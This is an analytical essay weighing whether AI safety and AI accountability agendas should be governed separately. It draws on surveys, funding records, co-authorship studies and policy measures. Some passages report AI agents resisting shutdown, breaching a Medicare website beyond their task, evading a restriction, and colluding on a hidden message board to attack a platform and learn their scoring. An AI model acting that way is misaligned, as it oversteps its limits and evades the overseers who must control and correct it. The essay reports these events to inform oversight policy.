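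Deaths are also a poor measure of many of the harms on the accountability agenda. A refused loan or a wrongful arrest rarely kills anyone, and the calculation includes no way to convert such harms into an equivalent number of deaths.

So, given a probability, the magnitude argument can rank the agendas, but it does not separate them in any of the four senses. Two harms can differ a thousandfold in size and still share a cause, a remedy and a regulator, as the harms from a leaking dam and a burst dam do.

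### A technical problem for any owner

Safety researchers have a stronger argument for separate causes, which Häggström sets out in three steps. People can probably build a machine, perhaps quite soon, that far exceeds humans in the skills needed to gain power. Almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a very capable system need not care about human welfare. Whatever its goal, such a system would have reason to keep itself running, gather resources and stop anyone from changing the goal. It might also hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them.

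None of these steps refers to a company, a profit or a race. Häggström wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet presented a convincing plan for giving such a system the right goals. Two years later, the United Nations panel warned that no scientific guarantee of obedience exists, which suggests that little had changed. Breaking up a technology firm or enforcing discrimination law would not produce a method for giving the system the right goals.

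But solving the technical problem might not remove the danger. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that people focus too much on the "rogue" system that escapes its makers. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, and how much easier it would make creating dangerous technologies. If he is right, a perfectly obedient system could also be catastrophic, and it would matter a great deal whom it obeyed and who could stop that person.

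The safety camp's proposals have also become less technical. Häggström describes a growing feeling among safety researchers that work on AI's goals is no longer enough and that somebody may have to slow AI's progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concludes that slowing it would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Such an agreement needs inspectors, and penalties for governments or laboratories that cheat, which is accountability in Bovens's sense. The technical argument therefore shows that the agendas differ in their immediate causes and in one kind of remedy, but not that different institutions should govern them.

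### One message or several

Campaigners have a more tactical reason to keep the two agendas apart. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, describes an imaginary astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth. She testifies before Congress but also posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people start to wonder how real the threat is. The essay argues that a similar lack of discipline hurt climate campaigners. Industries that stood to lose from climate policy spent decades portraying it as a left-wing hobby, and activists helped them by taking up every other left-wing cause.

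The essay is mainly about causes unrelated to AI, such as housing and immigration, and it accepts that the safety movement must fight over treaties, licences and liability. Wrongful benefit cuts by an algorithm have much more to do with AI than zoning does. But a commenter defending the essay extends its point to AI's present critics. The commenter writes that many people on the left think AI is a scam that does not work, so an alliance with them would tie the movement to people who reject its main premise.

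Some evidence suggests that a narrow message can succeed. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) recalls that people advised the campaign group ControlAI to talk about "current issues" instead of extinction. The group ignored them. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign on superintelligence and binding regulation. That is an impressive number for a small group, but nobody ran a broader campaign for comparison, and signing a statement is easy for a lawmaker.

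Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* takes the opposite view. It faults a technical community preoccupied with existential risk for sounding the alarm before building a coalition that could turn public anxiety and anger into political action. Early in 2026, PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, marched in London with Pull the Plug, a group concerned mostly with present harm. Attendance peaked at about 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* PauseAI kept its own demands and sign-up page, so the groups drew a larger crowd without having to agree on a message. The case for focus thus supports separate campaigns but leaves open whether the laws they seek should be separate.

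A subtler worry is that policymakers who hear about both agendas together will misunderstand loss of control. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* says policymakers are "still worried about the wrong risks". If a minister hears about loss of control and biased hiring software in the same briefing, she may think both are defects of today's chatbots that warning labels and bias audits will fix. But a bias audit cannot show whether a model would resist being shut down. Using a present harm to illustrate loss of control misleads her about both the danger and the remedy when the two have no causal link.

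This is a sound reason to define the two risks separately and to say which one an example illustrates, but a weak reason to leave present harms out. Some forecasters in the institute's survey expected smaller disasters to push governments to adopt protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, most probably through cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Investigating such an event would require people who understand the model and people who understand the hospital or power company that relied on it.

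### Who decides what "safety" means

Accountability researchers have their own reasons for keeping a distance, including the word "safety" itself. In *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic*, Deepak P. (2024) examined the burst of enthusiasm around the first AI safety summit in late 2023. Governments and corporations led it, with little involvement from academics who had spent a decade studying fairness, accountability and explainability in AI. He feared that those who popularised the word would also decide what it covered.

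In practice, he argued, it covered two things well: software that works as its makers expect, which programmers have long called quality control, and resistance to hackers and other malicious users. But a hiring system might reject a woman for reasons that track her gender. The program may have no bug in the usual sense, because nobody designed it to look for such correlations, and no hacker has tampered with it. She would have to prove the harm herself, but if the system gives no reasons, she may never learn that she was harmed.

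She needs transparency, of which Deepak P. distinguished three kinds: publishing the code and training data, publishing the objectives built into the system, and giving reasons for each decision. The American executive order of October 2023 instead required developers to share safety results with the government. A company could comply and still remain opaque to everyone its product affected. Deepak P. warned that exploitative systems might then keep operating under a "veneer of safety".

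His evidence that the word had already changed the law is thin. He compared the first draft of the European Union's AI Act, which used "safety" mostly to mean people's safety, with a 2023 press release that promised "safe" AI. But a press release has no legal force, and the same sentence also promised respect for fundamental rights.

His own example also offers a good reply. He calls the hiring system's fault misalignment, a term safety researchers use for a system whose behaviour departs from human values. If they take the term seriously, the rejected applicant's case already falls within their field, and the problem is the narrow reading of "safe" that companies and governments prefer. Accountability researchers might then do better to contest that reading than to abandon the word. Still, his example supports separability of definition, because an accountability researcher who accepted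 the narrow reading would have no word for what happened to the applicant.

### AlgorithmWatch's objection to the arithmetic

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to the way many safety advocates set priorities. Their paper sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously, but do not want hypothetical systems with human-level or greater intelligence to dominate policy when capable models already need governing.

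Those who would keep the two agendas apart first object to the probabilities assigned to existential risk from AI. Tossing a coin many times shows how often it lands heads, but a survey about superhuman AI collects personal judgements about something that has never happened. A footnote to the position paper quotes critics who say that existential risk from AI has "no reference class", meaning no set of similar past events from which to work out a rate. Multiplying such a judgement by a number of deaths gives a result that looks more certain than it is.

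Loi and colleagues object mainly to the version of this calculation that counts future generations. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean a million lives lost in expectation, more than the 750,000 deaths in the earlier example. With enough future people, almost any probability of extinction outweighs any harm that affects only the present. Loi and colleagues say that dialogue is impossible on these terms, because "one framework is designed to override the other".

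They add that the method is not neutral, though it seems so because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. It gives little weight to dignity and justice because they are hard to quantify. Many people think of rights as limits on what anyone may do, whatever the gains elsewhere. For example, a court would not excuse an employer's discrimination on the grounds that the firm spent the savings on preventing pandemics.

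This is a strong objection to longtermist arithmetic, but the case for worrying about catastrophe doesn't depend on it. The table above counts only people alive at the time, and the catastrophe still ranks far higher at the median experts' probabilities. Refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid the problem either, because a government that spends nothing on a risk is in effect treating it as negligible. The word "speculative" is also less accurate now that laboratory tests, reported by the United Nations panel, have found AI systems that break safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.

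Loi and colleagues also make the distraction argument. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reaches a similar practical conclusion, that researchers with limited resources should address the more urgent harms first. Neither text includes data on whether the distraction is real. Addressing the urgent harms first also works only if the others can wait, and people who expect superhuman AI within a few years think they can't.

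Their paper also sketches a chain that would connect the two agendas, in which human rights violations erode democracy, a weakened democracy fails to coordinate with others, and humanity then cannot deal with an existential threat. They admit that the possible bias against such complicated chains needs research. But if the chain is real, protecting rights is part of preventing catastrophe. AlgorithmWatch's case is therefore strongest as a reason to keep different rules for setting priorities, and gives little support to the idea that the harms are unconnected.

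### The better-funded partner

If the two rules ended up in one organisation, funding might determine which one prevailed. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on existential risk from AI over a decade. The money paid to train people who went on to work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the American government. In 2022, Open Philanthropy's programme placed one fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

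Loi and colleagues think companies find the safety agenda comfortable because worrying about losing control of advanced AI costs them nothing today. If the AI stays under control, profits continue, and if it does not, profits no longer matter. A company can fund safety research, appear responsible and avoid answering for the harm its products are doing. If the two movements merged, ranked causes by expected harm and depended on the same donors, a group that helps people appeal against benefit cuts would probably come last in every round of grants.

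The figures show that the safety side has money, but not how much more it has than the accountability side. The $336 million comes from a 2023 LessWrong post, according to the paper's notes, and the paper gives no comparable total for accountability work. The claim about comfort is also too broad. Research grants may suit the companies, but the pause letter's proposed moratorium on training their best models would directly hurt their business.

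Futerman, who wanted a coalition against the companies, would answer that two small movements will find it harder to oppose them than one large one. The scale of industry lobbying gives this argument some force. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* notes that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did. But an alliance does not require a shared budget. The fear of absorption supports a limited institutional separation, with separate money and leadership, that leaves both groups free to back the same bill.

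Britain's AI Safety Institute began with a broad brief and later lost part of it. When the government set it up in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

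The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that the institute's work would not change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the new partnership with a defence laboratory and warned that frontier models have weaknesses that could themselves endanger national security. The episode fits the fear of absorption, since the government dropped the focus on bias. But no one has shown that safety donors caused it, and the stated reasons were national security and crime.

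### Aircraft and airline staff

One can also defend the British decision as ordinary specialisation. An airline answers to an aviation authority for the condition of its aircraft, and to courts and equality bodies for whom it hires. An engineer who checks wings for cracks does not need to know employment law. The authority tests an aircraft before it carries passengers, while a discrimination case usually starts only after someone complains. Merging the aviation authority with an equality body would probably make each worse at its job.

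Häggström describes an existing division of labour in AI research between ethics and safety, although he also sees grey areas that large language models have made more conspicuous. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon requires different skills and more secrecy than finding out whether a lender treats women fairly.

But the comparison with airlines holds only if both offices exist, have legal powers and cover all the work between them. Otherwise, dividing the work can leave half of it undone. Aviation authorities can ground aircraft, whereas the British institute tests models largely because developers agree to let it. When the government removed bias from the institute's remit, it did not name another body in the announcement to take on that work. Discrimination law still applied to biased software, but a court can act only if somebody can find and prove the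 bias.

AI also differs from aviation in that both agendas can concern the same object. A cracked wing has no bearing on whether an airline promotes women, but thousands of companies may build hiring, lending and medical products on one general-purpose model, which may also be the model that safety researchers worry about. Even in aviation, safety and discrimination sometimes overlap. For example, an evacuation plan that leaves no way out for a passenger in a wheelchair is both unsafe and discriminatory.

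The argument from division of labour supports separability in the institutional sense, provided that each office has the power to act and the two share their findings. An equality regulator could then use the institute's access to test the model underlying a hiring product, and would tell the institute when job applicants' complaints suggested a fault in the model itself.

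## Do the two agendas compete for attention, and do their researchers work together?

The case for separate offices assumes that a government can work on catastrophe without neglecting present harm. The distraction argument denies this.

The argument that the two agendas compete for attention makes two claims. The first is that people who hear AI might kill everyone will worry less about biased software. The second is that funders, officials and researchers who take up extinction will have less money and time for everything else. Either could be true without the other. For example, a minister could move her staff from bias to catastrophe while voters went on worrying about both. Alarm about extinction could also make people warier of AI in general, and so more worried about biased software.

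### What extinction headlines do to people's worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments on whether these narratives draw people's attention away from the harms AI causes now. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Studies 1 and 3 took place in the United States, while Study 2 had equal numbers of American and British participants.

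One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

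The extinction headlines did make people take extinction more seriously. Those who read them rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction argument is right, they should also have rated immediate harms lower:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
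|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upward because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

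Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only the one from Study 1 is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in Study 2, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. This fall fits the distraction argument, but perceived impact rose slightly in the larger Study 3. That study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. The two studies differed in that Study 2 included British participants and had each person rate one randomly chosen statement per type of outcome instead of all of them. A small effect on some people, or for some harms, remains possible.

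Participants were also more worried about immediate harms than about an existential catastrophe to begin with. They rated AI as both more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so.

These results count against the simplest version of the claim, but the test was weak. Participants did not have to choose between the two kinds of risk and could rate both highly. Some of the experiments also asked people to rank outcomes or sign a petition, which comes closer to a choice, but the article's main text does not report those results. The treatment was only five headlines, read once. By 2024, even the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction. If that news had reduced people's concern about bias, it would have done so in every group, and the experiment could not have detected it. Hoes's summary, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than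 Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, is more careful than the article's title. She says only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

### Which warnings make people act

Even signing a petition takes more effort than worrying. Two organisations that want more public pressure on AI policy have measured what people would do about their worries.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, reported a trial in March 2026. The group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. On an index of that willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. These scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants then signed a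 real petition for AI regulation.

According to Transformer, Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but people were most willing to act on environmental harm.

The Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public concern about AI, ran the other test. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the foundation's October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans, which tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so they could not call everything important. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

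Each theme had only three messages, so wording matters a good deal. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, lowered the overall result for the mental health theme. But the two organisations used different methods in different countries and both found extinction at the bottom, so its poor result is probably not due to wording.

Neither organisation tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from other AI harms. To do that, researchers would have to show some people such a warning and see whether they were less likely than others to sign, for example, a petition about wrongful benefit cuts. The results do suggest that extinction is unlikely to draw much public attention away from other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 statement, and that searches for "AI regulation"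 were near zero until stories about suicides linked to chatbots appeared in August 2025.

In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, on Manifund, Social Change Lab asked for money to give AI safety campaigners and their funders evidence they could use immediately. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that worries about jobs and children will create demand for policies that also reduce catastrophic risk. This reverses the distraction argument, because present harms become a way to draw attention to catastrophe. Accountability campaigners may welcome the allies, but they have reason to ask whether those allies would stay once a law on frontier models had passed.

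### Money, staff and time in government

A person can worry about both AI safety and AI accountability, but a foundation's money and a parliamentary committee's hearing time are limited. The two agendas are most likely to compete for resources like these, and surveys of the public provide very little evidence about that competition.

Governments often do not follow public concern anyway. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports a late-2025 poll of 1,928 British adults in which 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. Almost three-quarters agreed that some uses should be restricted or banned on ethical or social grounds despite their economic benefits. The public wanted both safety and ethical limits, but the government's priorities matched neither very well. Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation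 is that most people care about AI but rank it below problems such as war and unemployment, and that elites and institutions decide policy on low-ranked issues. If so, the people whose attention matters most are a few hundred officials, lawmakers, donors and journalists, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants do not represent them well.

Even when resources are scarce, one camp's funding need not come out of the other's. AlgorithmWatch complained about the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety, but that spending is evidence of distraction only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to accountability work rather than, say, pandemic research.

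Some grant records exist for the ethics side, including those of the Ford Foundation, one of its main funders. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over how long.

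So these groups kept receiving money when extinction made the news. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, and ChatGPT had made every AI cause more fashionable. A handful of grants cannot show whether the groups would have received more or less if nobody had mentioned extinction.

There is even less evidence about staff. Open Philanthropy's fellowship in Senator Heinrich's office shows that safety funders can place people close to lawmakers, but not what the office would have worked on without the fellow.

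*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the Nature editorial, points out that governments had given time to existential risk, which had been discussed in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. But it did not displace other concerns in the American executive order of October 2023, which dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as safety tests. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive". At the first AI safety summit, held days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects close to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. That looks more like crowding out, although a summit favours problems that cross borders. Britain's institute later dropped bias from its work, but the government gave national security and crime as its reasons.

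The claim about resources is therefore largely untested. A proper test would compare budgets, job postings or committee hours before and after the risk of extinction from AI became news, with another technology as a control.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or ethics. The number of these papers per year more than tripled, from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Over the whole period, 2,959 papers matched only ethics keywords and 2,874 only safety keywords, so neither subject displaced the other at these conferences.

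Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers with whom. Their main result is that 83.1% of co-authorship links connect researchers in the same camp. They conclude that these collaborations join people who work only on safety or only on ethics.

This is hard to reconcile with another of their tables. The map includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of these, 27% matched only safety keywords, 22% only ethics keywords, and 51% both. It is odd that most links join specialists when half the people on the map matched both.

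The published percentages suggest that every author was counted in one camp or the other, with no mixed group. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' links go to other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links go to other ethics authors. If there are 100 links between the camps, there must be about 277 among safety authors (277 out of 377 is 73.5%) and 214 among ethics authors (214 out of 314 is 68.2%). Links within a camp then make up 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, which matches the published total, as it should if there are only two groups.

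Roytburg and Miller's 83.1% figure must include the mixed authors. Pure safety authors have no papers in the collection with an ethics keyword, and pure ethics authors have none with a safety keyword, so the two groups cannot have written any of these papers together. Without the mixed authors, every link would fall within a camp and the figure would be 100%. Roytburg and Miller therefore appear to have placed each mixed author in whichever camp that author leaned towards. If so, 83.1% means that about four in five links join people who lean the same way, which is a much weaker finding.

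Some of the leaning is also automatic, because a safety paper that two people write together counts towards both their scores and makes them look more alike. The same would happen if one divided computer scientists by whether they work on images or text. Roytburg and Miller checked their result against networks with shuffled labels or rearranged links, but shuffling and rearranging remove the resemblance that comes from sharing papers, so the real network was bound to look more divided.

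The 51% also doesn't mean that half of all researchers bridge the fields. The safety keywords included "testing" and "validation", so a fairness researcher who mentioned validating a method could count as mixed. Only 9.5% of papers matched both lists, so many of the mixed authors probably wrote about safety in one paper and ethics in another.

The abstract also states that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but in the results the 5% are authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers and found that 88.1% of the chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most research networks depend on a few prolific people for their connections, and the division between safety and ethics adds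 less than two percentage points to that concentration.

Their data on how many co-authorship steps separate researchers are more informative. A co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two.

| Maximum steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Pairs of authors from different camps are the least likely to be connected within three steps. Within five steps, they are connected more often than pairs of ethics authors, but less often than the 21.5% expected if labels were assigned at random. The camps are somewhat separate, but part of the apparent gap exists because ethics researchers are more loosely connected to one another.

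Co-authorship is also an incomplete measure of how the camps interact. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that people can read and use each other's work without writing together, and their collection omits journals and preprints, where much safety research appears. More importantly, co-authorship doesn't show whether the camps compete. Two groups might stay apart because one has taken the other's funding, or because they draw on different people and donors and have little to compete for.

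### Whether papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers say about the other field instead of who wrote them. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each of their 3,555 papers and give it two scores from 1 to 4. One measured how directly the paper engages with the other field's positions or with the tension between the fields. The other measured how far it integrates their concerns. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four modes of engagement, shown here without the 19 papers whose full text was unavailable:

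| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The scores behind the 95.4% show only an absence of engagement, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, so the figure is less damning than it sounds. Someone who writes about hidden backdoors in neural networks has no particular reason to discuss welfare algorithms, just as a cardiologist can publish on heart valves without mentioning cancer. The figure would mean more next to a comparable one for two neighbouring fields whose researchers get on well.

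The label "coexistence" also fits its papers loosely. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use it for groups that share a platform but talk past each other. Yet a paper that shows one problem belongs to both fields can also get this label if it doesn't discuss the other field's positions. Some of the 72 papers with this label may connect the two fields in practice without commenting on their disagreement.

Confrontation was more common in ethics papers (26, or 1.48%) than in safety papers (6, or 0.34%). One ethics paper, for instance, argued that fears about losing control presume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers were more likely to bridge the two sides, by 38 to 21. This fits Häggström's impression that most calls for the other side to step back came from ethics. But 26 papers in eight years of conferences are too few to suggest a campaign, and papers that make the distraction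 argument will tend to count as confrontation because the argument itself criticizes safety research. Safety researchers also do much of their arguing on forums such as LessWrong, which the collection leaves out.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by scoring 272 papers themselves, made up of the 172 that the model had first placed in the three rare modes and 100 of the rest. Agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was mediocre, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their scores differed from the model's, they then read its explanations and changed their own scores if they were persuaded, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures are not an independent check, because the model's explanations could influence the final human scores.

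The sample of 100 disengaged papers is also small. Even if the model had classified all 100 correctly, it could still have misclassified up to about 3% of the whole disengaged group, or roughly 100 papers, and the three rare modes combined contain only 163. The finding that most papers ignore the other field is still safe to believe, but the exact sizes of the three rare modes are not reliable.

Papers that engage with the other field often do so through questions about values. About 31% of the 59 bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. They typically applied a safety technique to the question of whose values a model should follow. None of the 59 worked on making models robust against attack, which was the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers.

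The two agendas share many other interests, including transparency. Ethics papers on the subject examine explanations that give a rejected applicant nothing to act on, while safety papers trace the mechanisms inside a model. Both use autoencoders, networks that compress data into a simpler form. Ethics papers use them to find bias, and safety papers use them to find recognisable concepts.

Researchers in both fields also doubt that tests measure what they are meant to. An ethics paper argues that many benchmarks never define what they measure. A safety paper warns that a probe meant to detect whether a statement is true may only be detecting the word "not". In each field, about three-quarters of the papers in the rare modes raised some concern about the evidence behind safety claims.

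The split is more uneven on governance. Of the 38 bridging papers from safety, 13 discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reporting, but only one of the 21 from ethics did. Of the 26 ethics papers that confronted safety research, 7 discussed it. These counts are small, and they come from a second language model whose results no human independently checked. If they hold up, ethics researchers, who have done much of the work on auditing AI, bring up oversight more often when arguing against safety researchers than when working with them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that funding, lobbying and geopolitics may drive much of the confrontation, but they did not study these factors.

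## Which measures serve both agendas, and where do they conflict?

It would matter less whether one office or two governed AI if the same laws served both agendas. Proposals to govern AI keep returning to six measures, and some of them serve both agendas much better than others do:

| Measure | For frontier safety | For accountability | Cost to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing with guaranteed access | Outsiders can look for dangerous abilities without relying on the developer's results | Outsiders can look for bias, and courts and regulators get evidence | Accountability gains little if the law covers only catastrophic risks; wider access makes theft of the model easier |
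| Incident reporting | Governments and other developers learn of a failure before it recurs | People find out that a system harmed them and can demand an explanation | Detailed reports can help attackers; a narrow definition leaves out wrongful decisions |
| Developer liability | Carelessness becomes more expensive | Victims can get compensation | Weak against the very worst disasters; large firms can absorb claims that would bankrupt small ones |
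| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report a danger before it does harm | Regulators learn what a company has concealed | Small, apart from the risk of leaking security details |
| Licensing of frontier developers | A government can stop a dangerous project in advance | Officials can punish a company by withdrawing its licence | Keeps out competitors; the regulator may come to depend on the firms it licenses |
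| Limits on open-weight release | Developers can still withdraw a dangerous model | Someone remains answerable for how people use it | Outsiders cannot inspect the model, and users depend on a few firms |

Whether a legal right to examine models serves both agendas depends largely on how the law is drafted. An evaluator with that right could check whether a model helps people make a pathogen, then use the same access to check whether it marks down job applicants with foreign names. If the law covers only the pathogen test, the developer can refuse the hiring test. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the two fields design evaluations together, but even a jointly designed laboratory test would miss faults that appear only in a particular hospital or country.

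Liability works better for accountability than for frontier safety. If a faulty program refuses a woman a loan, she can sue, and the prospect of many such claims gives the lender and the vendor a reason to test the program. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so one worth $50 billion faces the same loss from a disaster that costs $50 billion as from one that costs $5 trillion. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers could pay.

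Courts also have to divide the blame among the developer, the business that uses the model and anyone else who could have prevented the harm. Saeri and colleagues offer a useful starting point by defining responsibility in terms of who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen.

Protecting whistleblowers serves both agendas and conflicts very little with either. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, although some employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. A law that let those employees go to a regulator without risking their jobs would have served both people worried about uncontrolled agents and the people who ran the wiki.

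### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare site. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

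The people who would have to answer questions about the breach in public did not hear of it for three months:

| Period in 2026 | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not know |

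Control of the agent failed in two ways. It got around a restriction that a human researcher would have recognised as a refusal, and it lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. OpenAI did not notice the breach until its security team looked back over what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs.

In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency. In August 2026, an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites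 people familiar with the case, who said that OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. The Medicare breach was smaller but in one respect more worrying, because OpenAI had given that agent a task unrelated to hacking.

Disclosure was a separate failure. OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 am to an inbox where Services Australia collects security tips from the public, and nobody opened it for almost 36 hours. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate, though it described OpenAI's later cooperation as constructive.

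Australia was responsible for some of the delay. PM&C found that the government had good procedures for malicious cyberattacks, but that they did not suit this kind of incident. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider early on what it meant for AI policy. This shows what can go wrong when separate institutions each handle part of a problem. The cybersecurity staff did their job by confirming the weakness and starting to fix it, but Australia's AI safety institute did not know about the incident.

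Redress was mostly voluntary. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it would "take accountability" partly by helping to develop practical ways for AI developers and governments to handle such incidents. It also promised money for cyber defences and a local task force. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of a parliamentary committee.

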